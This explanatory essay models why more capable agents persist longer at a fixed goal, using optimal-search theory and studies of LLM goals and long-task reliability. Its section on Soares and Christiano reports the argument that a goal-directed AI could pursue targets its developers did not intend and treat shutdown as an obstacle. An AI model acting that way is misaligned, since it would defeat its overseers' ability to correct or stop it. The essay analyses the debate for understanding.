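# Why more capable agents pursue a fixed objective more persistently: the detour-cost model

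## Background: goals, obstacles and detours

An agent that runs into an obstacle can look for another way to its goal or give up. How long it keeps trying depends on how much it wants the goal and on how much effort each further attempt takes, which is easy to overlook.

Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, are due at a birthday dinner in the next town and want equally to be there. They normally take the train, but a flood has closed the line. Ana has a car and grew up in the area, so she drives round by a farm road on higher ground. Ben has no car and does not know the area. He looks up the buses, finds two changes and a long walk in the dark, and goes home. The only reason Ana gets there and Ben does not is that the detour is easier for her, though a guest who knew only who came might well conclude that she cared more about the dinner.

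An agent is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, an animal or a piece of software. Its *objective* is what it is trying to bring about, here arriving at the dinner. The *value of the goal*, V, is how much better reaching it would be than stopping now, in the same units as the costs. A *detour* is any other route to the goal after an obstacle closes the direct one, so the farm road and the buses both count. In the simplest version, *capability*, k, is a number that divides the agent's costs in time, effort, computation or money. If a car cuts a three-hour journey to forty-five minutes, k is 4 for that journey. Greater capability can also improve the odds of an attempt or reveal more detours, but these effects work differently and need separate treatment.

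*Persistence* is how much an agent will attempt or spend after setbacks before it abandons the goal. *Resourcefulness* is how many different workable detours it finds and uses. They often go together, but someone who calls the same unanswered number forty times is persistent and not resourceful. If someone gets through with the first alternative they try, we can't tell how long they would have kept going.

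### Expected value

Ana is not certain that the farm road is open. The standard way to weigh an uncertain attempt is by its expected value, or expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this as an average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose being at the dinner is worth 60 to each friend, in units that also measure money and bother. The farm road costs Ana 10 and gets her there with probability 0.8. The buses would cost Ben 40, and he gives himself a probability of 0.5 of arriving before everyone has left.

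Ana: 0.8 × 60 − 10 = 38

Ben: 0.5 × 60 − 40 = −10

Going home is worth 0, so Ana should set out and Ben should not. Suppose Ana finds the farm road under water. She knows a bridge upstream that has an even chance of getting her there, at a further cost of 20. Trying it has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10, which still beats going home. Ana therefore makes a second attempt after a failure, while Ben sensibly never sets out, even though neither has changed how much they value the dinner.

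The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry and unencumbered 10, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4, against 5 for taking it, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. We therefore need to know how much an agent prefers reaching its goal to stopping, not just that it does.

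If utility measures each person's own preferences, there is no obvious common scale for comparing Ana's with Ben's, so it is awkward to say that they want something equally. It is cleaner to compare Ben without a car to Ben with Ana's car and her knowledge of the roads. With the car and that knowledge, he sets out for the same dinner.

### Fixed ends and varying means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James used detours to distinguish minds from mechanisms. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it and never travel round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. His end is fixed and his path can change indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the end depends on accidents. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water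 lodge under an upturned jar, while a frog explores, swims back down and escapes under the rim, which James described as "the fixed end, the varying means". He took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the criterion of mentality.

Physiologists of the time were already using the test on harder cases. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one instead, and some writers took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord. James cited them to show that everyone relied on the same principle, but declined to say whether they had reasoned well.

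James's test is whether an agent can find a way round an obstacle. It distinguishes iron filings from lovers well, but works less well for comparing agents that both have purposes. A frog that never finds the rim of the jar may want air as badly as one that does. An observer can't use the test to tell whether an agent failed because its wish was weak or because it lacked the means.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) as they wrote programs with several steps. They counted an internal state as a goal if the model forms it before acting, different means can realise it, and it lasts while the model carries it out. The second requirement is James's varying means. They found 122 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier text, whose combined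 output encoded the next step. When they copied this signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same operation in C++. This worked about 87% of the time when they took the signal from the indentation a few tokens before the step began.

The signal also lasted through the step, but that is persistence over time, not persistence against obstacles. The models studied did not reliably keep to a goal when something unexpected got in the way. The main model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, so larger models may behave differently.

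### Soares and Christiano on wanting

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a stronger connection between obstacles and ability. He argued that language models' lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, were more or less the same fact. He was replying to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds.

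Soares used "wanting" to describe only a pattern of behaviour, not feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards it whatever obstacles come up. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say it of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Soares argued that finishing a long task requires this pattern. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance, so any plan will break, probably many times. An agent that switched targets at each break would not finish, so an agent that does finish must be good at noticing what has gone wrong and finding another way to the same target. Soares added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, and that an attempt to shut such a system down would be one more obstacle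 to it.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares later wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses the same idea on a page titled *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* The page says an AI could "possibly" cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist at roadblocks, since some simple drug discovery might be enough. It states with much more confidence that an AI would have to be dogged to cure ageing.

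Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thought that Soares had overstated the connection. A system can be very good at answering "which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. It may answer just as well about Y, in which case its skill is in working out what leads to what, and the person writing the prompt supplies the aim and can change it. Christiano granted that language models already proposed ways round obstacles when asked. But arguments about AI danger also depend on people being unable to control or test what the system wants. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, because a system trained to earn high reward in many different settings may come to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He saw no special role for long tasks in this process.

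Defenders of Soares replied that a want is still a want even if a prompt can change it, and that control is a separate question for later. Others pointed out that one can ask a system for the best next action, take that action, see what happens, and ask again. This process keeps moving toward its target even if no single answer contains a long-term want.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what one counts as the agent. The language model alone may be a tool for answering questions, while the model together with the program that keeps prompting it pursues a goal around obstacles, like Romeo at the wall. Soares is right that a long task can succeed only if some part of the system keeps returning to the goal, but Christiano is right that we can infer little from this about where the goal came from or how hard it would be to replace.

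Later experiments mostly concern Christiano's side of the argument. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money between themselves and another party. Most favoured equal splits, but they moved towards taking the larger payoff when the prompt hid the social setting. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a mechanism that would make redirection easy. The models they studied kept recomputing the goal from the task description in the prompt instead of carrying it forward from word to word. When the researchers altered what the relevant attention heads took from that description halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. Neither experiment involved a long project full of surprises, where Soares's argument is strongest.

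### The narrower question

Both men were arguing about whether an agent acquires wants as it becomes more capable. That question can be set aside by considering an agent that already has an objective, whether from a prompt, from training or from its own nature. If the agent becomes more capable while its objective stays the same, how much longer will it keep trying?

To answer this, one has to separate what an agent can do from how fully it applies itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as a fraction:

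goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

Suppose random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm and an agent's measuring skill would allow 18 cm. If the agent builds a tower of 17 cm, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm its skill allowed. A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job.

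*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that definitions of this general kind can make any agent count as directed at everything beyond its influence, unless they separate being optimised towards a goal from being able to reach it. The question about persistence makes sense only where the agent has some route to the goal.

Everitt and colleagues also tried a more direct measure. They had a model build a tower of 15 blocks, made the tower collapse, and watched whether the model started again. They treat the willingness to retry as a natural sign of goal-directedness, which it is when rebuilding takes each agent the same effort. But an agent that can rebuild with a tenth of the effort has reason to retry more often than another agent, even if its drive is no stronger.

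The detour-cost model isolates that effect by assuming an agent that always makes full use of its capabilities. "Detour-cost model" is only a descriptive label for a set of known results from search theory, the branch of economics and operations research that studies how to look for something when each attempt has a cost. The main source is Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), in which Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward and a cost of opening it. She opens them one at a time, may stop whenever she likes, and can always fall back on some initial reward. If the boxes are detours that all lead to the same goal, Pandora's problem is the one Ana faces at the closed railway. In that special case, Ana should next try the option with the highest probability of success per unit of cost, so she should try the farm road (0.8 for 10) before the bridge (0.5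 for 20).

The basic model assumes that the agent knows the cost and the odds of every detour it can see. It also assumes that the value of the goal is fixed, so neither failure nor effort already spent changes how much the goal is worth to the agent. The agent stops when continuing is no longer worth the cost, and the exact stopping rule follows from that. People do not always behave this way, and expected utility theory predicts their choices badly in many real situations. It is a better guide to what an agent would do if it weighed its options correctly.

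The model also makes the strong assumption that the detours are independent. Kadane and Simon (1975), in *Optimal Detection Search*, distinguish two problems. In the first, an object lies in at most one of several boxes, so each empty box makes the others more likely to hold it. In the second, each box has its own separate chance, and finding one empty doesn't change the chances for the rest. The basic model is of the second kind. Ana's flood doesn't quite fit either, because water over the farm road makes the bridge less likely to be passable. Weitzman lists such learning among the things his model leaves out, along with uncertain costs, deadlines and new opportunities that arise during the search. An agent that can learn from a failed attempt may find a good reason to stop early, and a more capable agent may find it sooner.

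## When an agent gives up: the abandonment rule

When an agent has only one detour left, the decision is easy to write down. An attempt costs c and reaches the goal with probability p, so its expected gain over stopping is pV − c. The agent should make the attempt if that gain is positive. Dividing by p turns this into a comparison of two numbers:

try the detour if c/p < V

The ratio c/p is the *price of success*, the average cost of one success. If Ben could repeat his bus journey with an even chance each time, he would need two journeys on average for each arrival, at a cost of 2 × 40 = 80. That is more than the 60 the dinner is worth to him, so he goes home. The price is 10/0.8 = 12.5 for Ana's farm road and 20/0.5 = 40 for her bridge, so she will try both if she has to. The highest price an agent will accept is its *abandonment threshold*, which is V in the basic model.

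The cost c is what the agent expects to spend on an attempt, whether or not it works. A failed attempt often costs more than a successful one. For example, Ana has to drive back if the road is flooded. When the two costs differ, c is their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

### Several detours

Most obstacles have more than one way around them. Suppose the detours are independent and the agent can try them in any order until one succeeds. The agent needs to know which to try first and when to quit.

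To find the order, take any plan and look at two neighbouring detours in it, i and j. If the agent gets as far as this pair, its expected spending on the two is:

i then j: c_i + (1 − p_i)c_j

j then i: c_j + (1 − p_j)c_i

The first line is smaller exactly when p_j c_i < p_i c_j, or equivalently c_i/p_i < c_j/p_j, so the detour with the lower ratio c/p should go first. Swapping the two doesn't affect the rest of the plan, because the chance of reaching the pair depends only on what comes before it, and the chance that both fail is (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) in either order. A swap therefore improves any plan in which a detour comes directly before one with a lower ratio, and enough swaps put the whole list in order of increasing c/p.

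An attempt at the end of the sorted list doesn't displace any other, so it is worth keeping only if its price is below V. If the plan leaves out a detour priced below V, adding it at the end improves the plan. The best plan therefore contains every detour priced below V and no others, and the agent stops when the next price reaches V.

The usual source for the ordering rule is Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane's *Optimal Problem-Solving Search* (1975). They studied *satisficing* search, in which the searcher needs only one solution, and any will do.

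Here are five detours for an agent whose goal is worth 10:

| Detour | Cost c | Success odds p | Price c/p | Expected gain pV − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0.4 | 15 | −2 |
| C | 9 | 0.3 | 30 | −6 |
| D | 8 | 0.2 | 40 | −6 |
| E | 9 | 0.1 | 90 | −8 |

The agent tries A and quits if it fails, so it has a 50% chance of success and an expected gain of 3. Trying B after A fails would raise the chance of success to 70% but cut the expected gain to 2. An agent that quit only after all five had failed would succeed about 85% of the time and lose 2.4 on average.

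The agent can't just start with whatever costs least, as C and D show. D costs less to attempt, but C has a higher chance of success relative to its cost. If the agent is committed to trying the second when the first fails, starting with C costs 9 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6 on average, and starting with D costs 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2.

An observer who saw this agent quit after A would learn little about how much it valued the goal, because any V between 4 and 15 produces the same behaviour. The agent would try B only if V rose above 15 or B's cost fell below 10, and greater capability can lower that cost without changing the objective.

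The threshold applies to the next attempt, not to the total cost so far. Suppose V is 10 and two detours each cost 6, with odds of success of 0.7 and 0.65. Cost divided by odds is about 8.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. Both are below V, so the agent should try the second detour if the first fails. If both fail, it has spent 12 on a goal worth 10. The second attempt was still justified, because the first 6 was gone whatever the agent did next, and the second 6 gave it a 65% chance of something worth 10. The agent gives up when no remaining detour is worth its cost, however many have failed.

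A detour's price, its cost divided by its chance of success, depends only on that detour. Barnett and Cohen (1983) point out in *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems* that a newly discovered method can therefore be added to the existing order without rearranging the rest. This fails when an agent has to undo a failed attempt before it can try anything else. Suppose one repair costs 2, works half the time and costs another 6 to undo if it fails. A second repair costs 3, also works half the time and never needs undoing. The first has the lower price, 4 against 6. But starting with it costs 2 + 0.5 × (6 + 3) = 6.5 on average, while starting with the second costs 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The agent should try the second repair first, because it then never has to undo one repair in order to try the other.

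### Detours behind other detours

Simon and Kadane also dealt with the harder case in which some detours become available only after others. In their example, an unknown number of treasure chests lie buried at several sites, and a digger removes the earth a foot at a time. For each slice, the digger knows the cost of removing it and the chance that it will uncover a chest. If the slices could come out in any order, the digger would start with the one that has the lowest cost relative to that chance. But the digger has to remove the first two feet before the third, so a slice with poor odds may be worth digging to reach what lies under it.

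Geiger and Barnett, in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (1991), work through a case with eight slices, in which digging a slice can also reveal that there is nothing below it. The top slice at one site costs 10 and uncovers a chest with probability 0.1, so its own price is 100, the worst of all eight. With probability 0.8, however, it opens the way to a slice that costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. The digger can treat the two as a single detour:

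cost: 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8

odds: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

price: 10.8/0.74 ≈ 14.6

Adding two more slices from another branch below lowers the whole bundle's price to about 14.1. The top slices at the other two sites have prices of 40 and 50, and what lies beneath the first is even worse value. The best plan therefore starts with the slice that looks worst on its own.

Suppose two diggers both value a chest at 20 and face the same costs. One looks only at the surface slices, finds every price above the threshold, and gives up. The other looks further down, starts work, and has about an 83% chance of finding a chest.

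Kadane and Simon turned the idea of a bundle into a general method. Among all the bundles of searches that could come first, the agent carries out the one with the highest ratio of success probability to cost, then repeats this with the remaining searches. If even the best bundle's cost divided by its success probability exceeds V, no other plan is worthwhile either, and the agent should stop. In *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (1977), Kadane and Simon later proved that their algorithm can produce every optimal plan and no others.

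Finding the bundles can be hard, though. Geiger and Barnett's algorithm is fast when each slice lies directly under only one other. If a search can require several others first, the problem is NP-hard (Orponen and Greiner, 1990), so no known method solves every large case quickly. An agent with many options that depend on one another may therefore give up too soon, not having worked out what a demanding first step would make possible.

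### One hidden object

The other case is a search for a single hidden object, such as a set of lost keys, where failing to find it in one place makes it more likely to be in the remaining places.

*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, Berkeley report, 1968; published in *Operations Research*, 1969) analyses this kind of search with an option to quit. An object is in exactly one of several boxes, with probability p_i of being in box i. Searching box i costs c_i and, if the object is there, finds it with probability α_i, so the searcher may overlook it and have reason to search that box again. Finding the object earns a reward R, which corresponds to V. The next search of box i succeeds with probability α_i p_i, so its price of success is c_i/(α_i p_i).

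After a failed search of box i, the searcher updates the odds:

for box i: p_i becomes (1 − α_i)p_i / (1 − α_i p_i)

for any other box j: p_j becomes p_j / (1 − α_i p_i)

If a target is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and searching the correct box finds it with probability 0.5, then a failed search of one box lowers the probability that the target is there from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the probability that it is in the other box to 2/3.

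The swapping argument still works, because searching two boxes in either order leaves the searcher with the same beliefs. Ross used it to prove that if every box has the same reward, the searcher should either search the box with the highest ratio of success probability to search cost or stop.

This result doesn't hold in the same form when the rewards differ. In one of Ross's examples, the object has a 3/4 chance of being in box 1, where it is worth nothing, and is otherwise in box 2, where it is worth 210. Searching box 1 costs 5, searching box 2 costs 10, and a search always finds the object if it is there. The searcher should start with box 1, because finding the object there saves the cost of searching box 2. This plan has an expected value of 45, compared with 42.5 for going straight to box 2. With unequal rewards, Ross could prove only that the searcher should either search the box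 with the best ratio next or never search it.

Ross also noted that a penalty for stopping empty-handed has the same effect as raising the reward by the same amount. If giving up means Ana owes her host an apology that she would pay 5 to avoid, her threshold for the dinner rises from 60 to 65.

Even with the best order, the agent must still decide when to stop. With independent detours, the prices can only rise as the agent works down its list, but here a failed search can lower the price of the next one. Ross gives an example with a reward of 100 and two boxes that each cost 50 to search. The object is in box 1 with probability 0.4, and a search there always finds it. It is in box 2 with probability 0.6, and a search there finds it with probability 0.65. The prices are 125 and about 128, both above the reward, so an agent that compared only the current prices with R would quit at once.

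If the agent searches box 1 anyway, that search loses 10 on average. But if the search fails, the object must be in box 2, where the price has now fallen to 50/0.65, or about 77. Searching box 2 until the object turns up is then worth about 23. This happens with probability 0.6, so it adds about 13.8 to the plan's value, for a total of about 3.8. The agent has to look three searches ahead to see that the plan is worthwhile, because searching each box once loses 1 on average and the plan shows a gain only when it includes a second search of box 2.

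Ross also showed that the searcher should carry on until the object turns up if the sum of c_i/(α_i R) over all boxes is below 1. Suppose that no box is worth searching for its own sake, so that α_i p_i R ≤ c_i, and therefore p_i ≤ c_i/(α_i R), for every box. The probabilities add up to 1, because the object is in one of the boxes, so this sum must be at least 1. If the sum is below 1, at least one box is always worth searching for its own sake, however many searches have failed.

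Suppose two boxes each have a detection probability of 0.5 and the reward is 10. If a search costs 3, each box contributes 3/(0.5 × 10) = 0.6 and the sum is 1.2, so there is no guarantee. If the boxes are initially equally likely to hold the object, the searcher should not begin, because finding it takes 3.5 searches on average, which costs 10.5, and no plan for quitting partway does better than breaking even. If a search costs 2.4, the sum is 0.96 and the guarantee holds. Finding the object then costs 8.4 on average, and the searcher should keep searching until the object is found.

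The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At a cost of 2.8 the sum is 1.12, but finding the object costs 9.8 on average, so a searcher who starts with equal odds should still search until they find it. In Ross's example with the reward of 100, the sum is about 1.27 and searching is still worthwhile. For the two equally likely boxes, the best plan changes from never starting to never stopping as the cost falls past about 2.86, so a small change in cost can greatly change how long a searcher is prepared to go on.

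All this assumes that the object is somewhere the searcher can look. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (1973) adds the possibility that it is in a place nobody can search, so a long enough run of failures is a good reason to quit.

The rule also works only if every search costs something. Ross describes two boxes, with a reward of 10 for finding the object in either. The first is free to search and holds the object with probability 0.1, but each search finds it only half the time when it is there. The second costs 1 to search and holds the object with probability 0.9, and a search always finds it when it is there. The free box always has the better ratio, so a searcher who follows the ratio looks in it forever and earns 1 on average. A searcher who takes a few free looks and then pays for the other box earns about 9. It is much the same mistake to keep calling an unanswered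 number because calls are free when the house is a short walk away.

AI agents can follow such a rule if they know the odds. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a language model three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could check a box, which shrank the prize to a known fraction of its value, or commit to a guess. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability exceeds that fraction, and otherwise to check it. A small model with 8 billion parameters followed this policy in 94% of cases when the prompt included the odds and the model could reason before acting. It followed the policy in 20% of cases with the odds but no reasoning, and in 23% with reasoning but no odds.

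The last figure is only a weak criticism, since no agent can apply the policy reliably without knowing the odds. A coding task in the same study provides stronger evidence. The model had to open a data file of unknown format, and it could either run a small test first or try its code straight away. File names gave clues to the format, and the model had trained on many examples with rewards that took costs into account, yet it always ran a test first, even when the cost of trying the code was relatively low. When Ding and colleagues gave it explicit estimates of the odds, the model adjusted its choice to the costs. The model could not give up in either task, so the study tests how models weigh costs against odds, not whether they give up at the right time.

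### Routes that reach the goal in part

Some detours succeed only partly. Ana might find a route that gets her there in time for dessert, and then have to decide whether to take it or keep looking. We can't describe such a route with a single cost of success.

Weitzman solved this problem for Pandora, who can keep the best reward she has found while she opens more boxes. He gave each box a *reservation price*, z. This is the reward in hand that would leave her indifferent between stopping and opening that box. If opening a box takes no time, z satisfies:

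c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the uncertain reward in the box and E is the average over its possible values. The average improvement on z equals the cost of opening the box. Pandora should open boxes from the highest reservation price downward, and stop when the best reward in hand is above the reservation price of every unopened box.

The abandonment rule is a special case. If a box contains V with probability p and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes c = p(V − z), so z = V − c/p. The box with the lowest price of success, c/p, then has the highest reservation price. With nothing in hand, Pandora opens a box only if z is above 0, meaning c/p is below V.

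When an agent has already secured a partial success, its threshold falls by the value of that success. Suppose a friend has a standing offer to drive Ana over in time for dessert, which is worth 30 to her. Her threshold for arriving on time is then 60 − 30 = 30, so the farm road, at 12.5, is still worth trying, but the bridge, at 40, is not. A partial success can therefore make an agent give up sooner on the full goal, even though it values that goal as much as before.

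In Weitzman's own example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and can research two technologies, alpha and omega, though it will use only one. It should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and worth more on its own. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and will save either 100 or 55, with equal odds. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7 if the firm could pursue only one of them.

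The reason is that the firm can still fall back on alpha if omega fails. If it starts with alpha and gets 100, it stops and never finds out whether omega would have paid 240. If it gets 55, it should research omega anyway, because doing so is worth about 56. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 overall, and starting with alpha 55.9. The reservation prices lead to the same choice without anyone having to compare whole plans. Because the results arrive late, the firm has to discount them:

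alpha: z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5z)/1.1, so z ≈ 55.8

omega: z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z)/1.21, so z ≈ 58.0

Only the outcomes better than z affect a box's place in the order, so omega's 80% chance of producing nothing matters less than you might expect. Weitzman concluded that long shots with large payoffs are often worth trying early. An agent that tries a long shot first is not necessarily reckless, provided it can still go back to something safer.

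The advantage does not depend on the delays. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which the agent already has a reward of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first has a 50% chance of containing 14, the second has a 20% chance of containing 18, and otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one, the first would be better, with an average gain of 1 against 0.6. But the reservation prices are 12 and 13, and an agent that can open both does better by starting with the second, averaging a total of 11.4 instead of 11.3. The difference here is tiny, but in other cases looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily worse.

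Scully and Terenin explain that Weitzman's rule can fail when the rewards are correlated, or when the agent may take a box without opening it first, although similar rules often still do well.

Researchers have begun to use the rule to run AI systems. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) uses reservation prices to determine which of several models are worth consulting on a task. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the rule to a single model that can answer the same question repeatedly. Each new answer is a box with the same cost and the same spread of quality, so the threshold stays the same however many poor answers have come before. The system should keep generating answers until one beats the threshold. But the spread of quality is not known in advance. The system has to estimate it from the answers it has already seen, and no single stopping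 policy can keep the resulting loss within a fixed limit for every possible spread.

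## How capability lowers the price of a detour

The agent with five detours and a goal worth 10 gave up after detour A, because B's price of 15 was more than the goal was worth. Suppose the agent becomes faster at everything, so all its costs fall by a factor of k. Its odds stay the same, and the goal is still worth 10 to it. The price of each detour falls from c/p to c/(kp), so B is worth trying once k passes 1.5, C once it passes 3, D once it passes 4 and E once it passes 9.

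| k | Detours it will try | Chance of success | Average spending | Spending if all of them fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A, B | 70% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | 83.2% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | A, B, C, D, E | 84.9% | 1.1 | 3.4 |

At k = 10 the agent will try E after four failures, even though E has only a one in ten chance of working. The attempt is worthwhile because its expected value is 1 (a 10% chance of gaining 10) and its detour cost is now only 0.9, though it might look obsessive to an onlooker. It adds little to the agent's chance of success, because the agent tries E only when everything else has failed, and E usually fails too.

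As k grows, the number of detours the agent will try never falls, but the total amount it will spend on them can fall. It gives up after spending 5 at k = 5 and after spending 3.4 at k = 10, so a supervisor who looked only at total spending would think the more capable agent had given up more easily.

Persistence also grows in jumps. The agent behaves the same way at k = 4.5 and k = 9, although its capability has doubled, and a slight improvement then adds a fifth detour. Someone who tested it at several points in that range might conclude that capability has no effect on persistence.

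### More able or more eager

The agent tries a detour if c/(kp) < V. Multiplying both sides by k gives:

c/p < kV

This is the rule for an agent with the original costs and a goal worth kV. The same is true of whole plans. If a plan succeeds with probability P and would cost C on average at k = 1, its expected gain is:

PV − C/k = (P × kV − C)/k

Dividing every plan's score by the same k doesn't change which plan is best, so the choice depends only on the product kV. An agent five times as capable therefore makes the same choices as one that values the goal five times as much. With k = 5 and V = 10, or with k = 1 and V = 50, the agent tries A, B, C and D in that order and refuses E. This equivalence also holds for bundles of detours and the search for a single hidden object, since those are also choices between plans.

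So we can't work out how much an agent wants something just by watching which detours it takes. It helps to know what the detours cost the agent, since detour C costs the capable agent 1.8 and the eager one 9. Another way to tell them apart is to offer both agents a route that always works but has a fixed cost of 20, however skilled the agent is. The eager agent will take it if A and B have failed, but the capable agent never will, because the goal is worth only 10 to it.

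The equivalence fails if costs fall unevenly. Suppose 5 of B's cost of 6 is a permit fee and 1 is work. B's price stays above 5/0.4 = 12.5 however fast the agent becomes, so an agent with V = 10 will never try it. Doubling V to 20 would make B worth trying even if the agent got no faster.

Capability can also be specialised. If the agent learns a trick that cuts the cost of D from 8 to 0.6, D's price drops from 40 to 3, and the agent now tries D, then A, and then quits. Raising V could not have caused this, because a higher V only adds detours to the end of the list. A change in the order therefore means that costs or odds have changed.

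A more capable agent may also find detours that were not on the list, and it may have better uses for its time, which lowers V itself. Either change breaks the equivalence.

### Better odds

Capability can raise an attempt's chance of success instead of lowering its cost. Doubling p halves the price, just as halving c does, so an agent whose chances all double will accept the same detours as one whose costs all halve. But the agent with better chances will need fewer detours, because its attempts fail less often. In the five-detour example, doubling the chances makes A certain to work, so the agent never tries B. If the costs halve instead, A still fails half the time, and the agent then tries B.

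The effect is largest for detours with many steps. If every step has to go right, and each goes right with probability r regardless of the others, a detour of n steps succeeds with probability r^n. For 20 steps:

r = 0.90: 0.90^20 ≈ 0.12

r = 0.99: 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If the whole detour costs 1, its price falls from 8.2 to 1.2 as per-step reliability rises from 90% to 99%. An agent with V = 5 therefore skips the detour at 90% and takes it at 99%. The switch happens at about 92.3%, where the detour succeeds one time in five and its price equals V.

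Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% multiplies a detour's chance of success by 1.1 for every step. This has the same effect as k = 1.1 for a one-step detour, k = 6.7 for 20 steps, and k of nearly 14,000 for 100 steps. Higher reliability therefore lowers the price of long detours far more than that of short ones, and can change which detour an agent tries first. At 90%, an agent would try a one-step detour costing 3 before a 20-step detour costing 1, but at 99% it would try the 20-step detour first.

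Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a given success rate s:

n = ln(s)/ln(r)

A detour breaks even when its success rate is at least c/V, so substituting c/V for s gives the longest detour the agent will accept. With c = 1 and V = 5, that limit is 15 steps at 90% per-step reliability and 160 steps at 99%. Doubling V to 10 raises the limit at 90% to only 21 steps. For an agent facing long detours, a modest gain in reliability can matter much more than a large increase in the value it places on the goal.

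These figures assume that the agent pays the full cost even if it goes wrong at the first step. Suppose instead that each of the 20 steps costs 0.05 and the agent notices any mistake immediately and stops. At 90% reliability, an average attempt then costs only 0.44, the price falls from 8.2 to 3.6, and an agent with V = 5 should take the detour after all. Noticing mistakes early can therefore increase persistence as much as making fewer of them.

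### Do long tasks fail in this way?

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend the formula r^n as a baseline for comparison, not as a description of how agents behave. For an agent that makes each of four repairs with probability 0.8, the formula predicts that it will complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, something besides the number of steps is lowering its success rate. The later repairs may be harder, or the earlier ones may have caused new problems.

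*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) compared the formula's geometric curve with a straight line and a sudden drop. Nine language models each attempted four kinds of task at several lengths. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance held steady up to some length and then dropped sharply. In the task most like an agent's work, a model had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen.

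The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the tasks were artificial, so the specific success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The shape of the curve is more interesting. A geometric curve fit best of the three candidates, but it assumes that reliability is constant within a run, and in the longer runs average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

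Sinha and colleagues found one reason for such a decline. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to look up a word each turn and keep a running total. Most could do the first step almost perfectly, but when they answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

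Researchers have also disagreed about whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. The chance that an agent which has not yet failed will fail at the next moment is called the *hazard*, and a constant hazard gives the geometric curve. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew an earlier suggestion that the hazard was roughly constant. Gus Hamilton had analysed data from METR, which measures the length of task AI agents can complete, and found that a declining hazard fitted every AI model's results better than a constant one.

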